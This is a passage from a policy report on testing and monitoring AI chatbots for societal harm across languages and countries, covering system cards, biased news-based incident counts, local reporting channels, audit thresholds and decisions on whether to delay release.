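Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise on evaluations "clear, albeit nonbinding" and a massive step forward. To keep it from becoming a box-checking exercise, they want independent evaluators to run tests and detailed results to be published regularly. Some companies already give researchers special access, but they choose which researchers get it.

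The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the commitments in a July 2026 follow-up brief. The brief offers advice but no test results, and it covers weapons and advanced cyberattacks rather than societal harm. The Forum suggests three tiers of language coverage: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages.

The tiers would need different criteria for societal harm. An attacker who wants help with a weapon can pick whichever language has the weakest safeguards, so the brief recommends testing jailbreaks in more languages than people ordinarily use. Election rumours, by contrast, mostly hurt people who live where the rumours spread. A language with only two million speakers might therefore belong in the top tier for societal harm if the region where it is spoken has a recent history of ethnic violence.

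In *Building Momentum*, a post published just after the summit, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promises to track what companies do about their summit commitments before Geneva. Companies have kept earlier voluntary AI commitments to very different degrees, so it would help to name each company and each language tested.

### Reading a system card

Companies usually describe their tests in a system card, the safety report they release with a model. Government buyers can't assume that a system card covers their languages, since most of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues surveyed contained nothing about unequal performance.

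An average across languages can hide poor performance in one of them. If a model handles 100% of harmful requests properly in nine languages and 90% in the tenth, its developer can truthfully report an average of 99%, even though speakers of the tenth language would get a harmful answer to one in ten such requests. The Frontier Model Forum advises against a single combined score and recommends reporting separate results for each language and type of harm.

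Buyers can't tell from a list of tested languages which countries the tests cover. A test in Spanish may use Spain's laws and parties, and its results would be little evidence of how the model answers voters in Bolivia. Buyers should ask which countries the questions concern, whether people there wrote them, and whether the company tested the app or only the model behind it.

### A country with little reporting can look safe

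After release, many people would look first at incident databases and the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, offer a way to see how misleading such counts can be. They collected English-language online news about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described negative effects. It found 12,385 of them:

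| Country | Articles on harm from AI | Outlets | Articles per outlet | Share covering misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 69 | 116 | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 18 | 117 | 18.4% |
| India | 1,255 | 4 | 314 | 16.4% |
| Australia | 561 | 7 | 80 | 21.9% |
| Israel | 266 | 4 | 67 | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 3 | 69 | 18.9% |

The American total is 39 times South Africa's and more than six times India's, although India has about four times as many people as the United States. Much of the gap comes from the number of outlets in the sample. The average Indian outlet published 2.7 times as many of these articles as the average American one, so ranking countries by articles per outlet gives quite a different order from ranking them by total.

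Several steps in the method favour some countries over others. The search terms came from *New York Times* articles and an incident database, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the pages they found, partly because of paywalls. They also excluded everything not in English. They acknowledge these limits and recommend using news coverage only to supplement other evidence.

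The study counted articles about AI risks, not incidents, so it doesn't measure how many incidents each country misses. But incident databases rely heavily on news articles, so a country whose incidents are rarely reported can look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 serious incidents in one country, where journalists report 40% of them and a database picks up half of those reports, so it records 20. In a second country it causes 300, but journalists report 5% of them and the database picks up a fifth of those reports, so it records three. The second country looks nearly seven times safer, although it had three times as many incidents.

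The press also influences which harms seem important. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.7% of the South African articles and 25.2% of the Israeli ones. The difference may reflect what people in each country experience, or only what editors choose to cover. An evaluator can use such articles to find harms to test for, but not to estimate how common those harms are.

### Finding harm after release

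**Local reporting channels** can catch harms that neither the news nor a foreign database records. People need to be able to report a harmful answer in their own language, by voice message if that is how they communicate, and someone who knows the country has to read the report. Fact-checkers, election officials and minority organisations should have an official contact at the company, so that they don't depend on personal connections as groups in Myanmar did.

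A lack of complaints can mean that nothing went wrong or that the reporting channel doesn't work. A local partner can test the channel by submitting 20 examples of harmful answers and counting how many get a competent reply within two days. If only five do, the lack of other complaints is not evidence of safety.

Two independent channels also make it possible to estimate how many cases both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of cases that the two channels found, and *m* here is the number that both found, then:

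*estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Suppose a hotline records 60 different harmful answers in a month, fact-checkers find 40, and eight are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 8, or 300, although the two lists together contain only 92. Both channels probably tend to find the same conspicuous cases, which would make the estimate too low, so it works better as a rough minimum.

**Repeated audits** can find problems even when nobody complains. The team should keep some questions fixed to measure change and replace the rest to cover new rumours. It should also run the audit after every major update, for the same reason that Article 34 requires a new assessment before a critical new feature.

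**Usage data by country** lets officials use an error rate to estimate the number of harmful answers. Estonian officials can't use an EU-wide figure, such as ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly users, to work out how many people ask about politics in Estonian or Russian. They need weekly counts by country, language and broad topic. The company should withhold counts so small that they might identify someone, particularly where the police want to identify people who ask about protests.

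**Thresholds** determine when these signals lead to action. A company that sets them only after seeing the figures will be tempted to explain bad results away. Suppose the rule allows at most 5% of answers about elections to be harmful, and a team grades 300 such answers a month. The team could investigate whenever it finds 16 or more harmful ones. If the true rate is 8%, it will investigate in about 97% of months. If the true rate is 3%, it will investigate in about 2% of months, or roughly one false alarm every four years.

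A second audit with new questions can confirm the problem before the company switches anything off. A set of thresholds for one invented country might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly audit | 16 of 300 election answers harmful | repeat within three days; if confirmed, replace election answers with a link to the election commission |
| Local reports | one confirmed answer that encourages violence against a group | block similar answers the same day and warn local partners |
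| Usage | questions about elections triple within a week | audit weekly |
| Test of the reporting channel | fewer than 15 of 20 examples get a competent reply | stop treating a lack of complaints as reassuring |

The thresholds should differ between countries. A lower threshold makes sense where moderators miss more and few other sources correct errors, because each harmful answer does more damage there. The company should name the person who can act on each threshold, including at weekends and in the days before an election.

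### Deciding without local evidence

Sometimes a company or regulator has to decide about a release before anyone has tested the chatbot in the country. There are four main options:

| Decision | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | early damage could be severe or irreversible, and a local test would be quick | people go without a useful tool or turn to a worse one |
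| Limit features | the danger is mostly in a few topics or functions, such as voting advice | filters may work badly in the local language and block harmless questions |
| Release with monitoring | the company can detect a problem and fix it within days | the first users bear the risk, and slow damage may go unnoticed |
| Release as elsewhere | language, media and moderation closely resemble those of a tested country, where results were far below the limit | if the resemblance is weaker than it seems, nobody may notice |

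The case for releasing a model on the same terms as elsewhere is weakest for low-resource languages. Olofsson describes a 2026 test in which models refused harmful requests less than half as often in some West African languages as in English. She also cites UbuntuGuard, a test based on questions from 155 experts in six African countries. UbuntuGuard found that English-centred tests systematically overestimate safety in other languages.

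The choice between delay and monitored release depends largely on how fast monitoring works. Suppose officials think there is a one in five chance that a chatbot is harmful in their country. A safe chatbot brings 10 units of benefit a month, while a harmful one does 30 units of net damage a month until someone stops it. If officials delay release by two months to run a reliable local test, a safe chatbot is in use for ten months of the first year, and the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 × 10, or 80 units. If they release it immediately and monitoring lets them stop a harmful chatbot after one month, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 × 12 − 0.2 × 30, or 90 units. With no monitoring, a harmful chatbot would run all year, and the expected benefit would be 24 units.

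In this example, monitored release is therefore better than delay only if monitoring catches the problem within about 2.7 months. If the release comes just before a tense election and the first month's damage could be 300 units instead of 30, the expected benefit drops to 36 and delay is clearly better. Averages like these are also a poor guide when the damage could include deaths, because the people who benefit from a chatbot may not be the people a mob attacks.

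Delaying a release until there is local evidence also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. A farmer or nurse in a poor country may have fewer experts to ask than one in Germany, so a useful chatbot could help them more. An outside source of news may also be most valuable where the state controls the press, but the government there could cite the lack of local evidence as a reason to keep it out. Regulators should therefore publish what evidence would end a delay and set a date by which they will decide.

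The benefits may not transfer either. Olofsson cites a World Bank report describing AI tools for health, farming and education that gave inconsistent and sometimes dangerous answers in low-resource languages. Anyone estimating what Hausa speakers would lose if a chatbot were withheld from them should check how well it helps them in Hausa, rather than assume they would lose as much as English speakers.

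A rule requiring every kind of evidence before release would probably keep companies out of small markets, since an experiment on people can need thousands of participants. Testing the chatbot's answers takes much less work. Two local graders can each read 300 answers in about ten hours, so a delay of a few weeks is usually enough to write the questions and get a first estimate of *a*. If the rate is far below the limit, the company can release the chatbot with monitoring and run the experiments later. If the problem is mainly in answers about elections, it can release the chatbot with those answers restricted.

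Monitoring after release depends on someone being able to stop the chatbot. A company can change or withdraw an app, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Monitoring such a model can still warn the public and help platforms improve their filters, but release can't be undone, so local testing has to come first.
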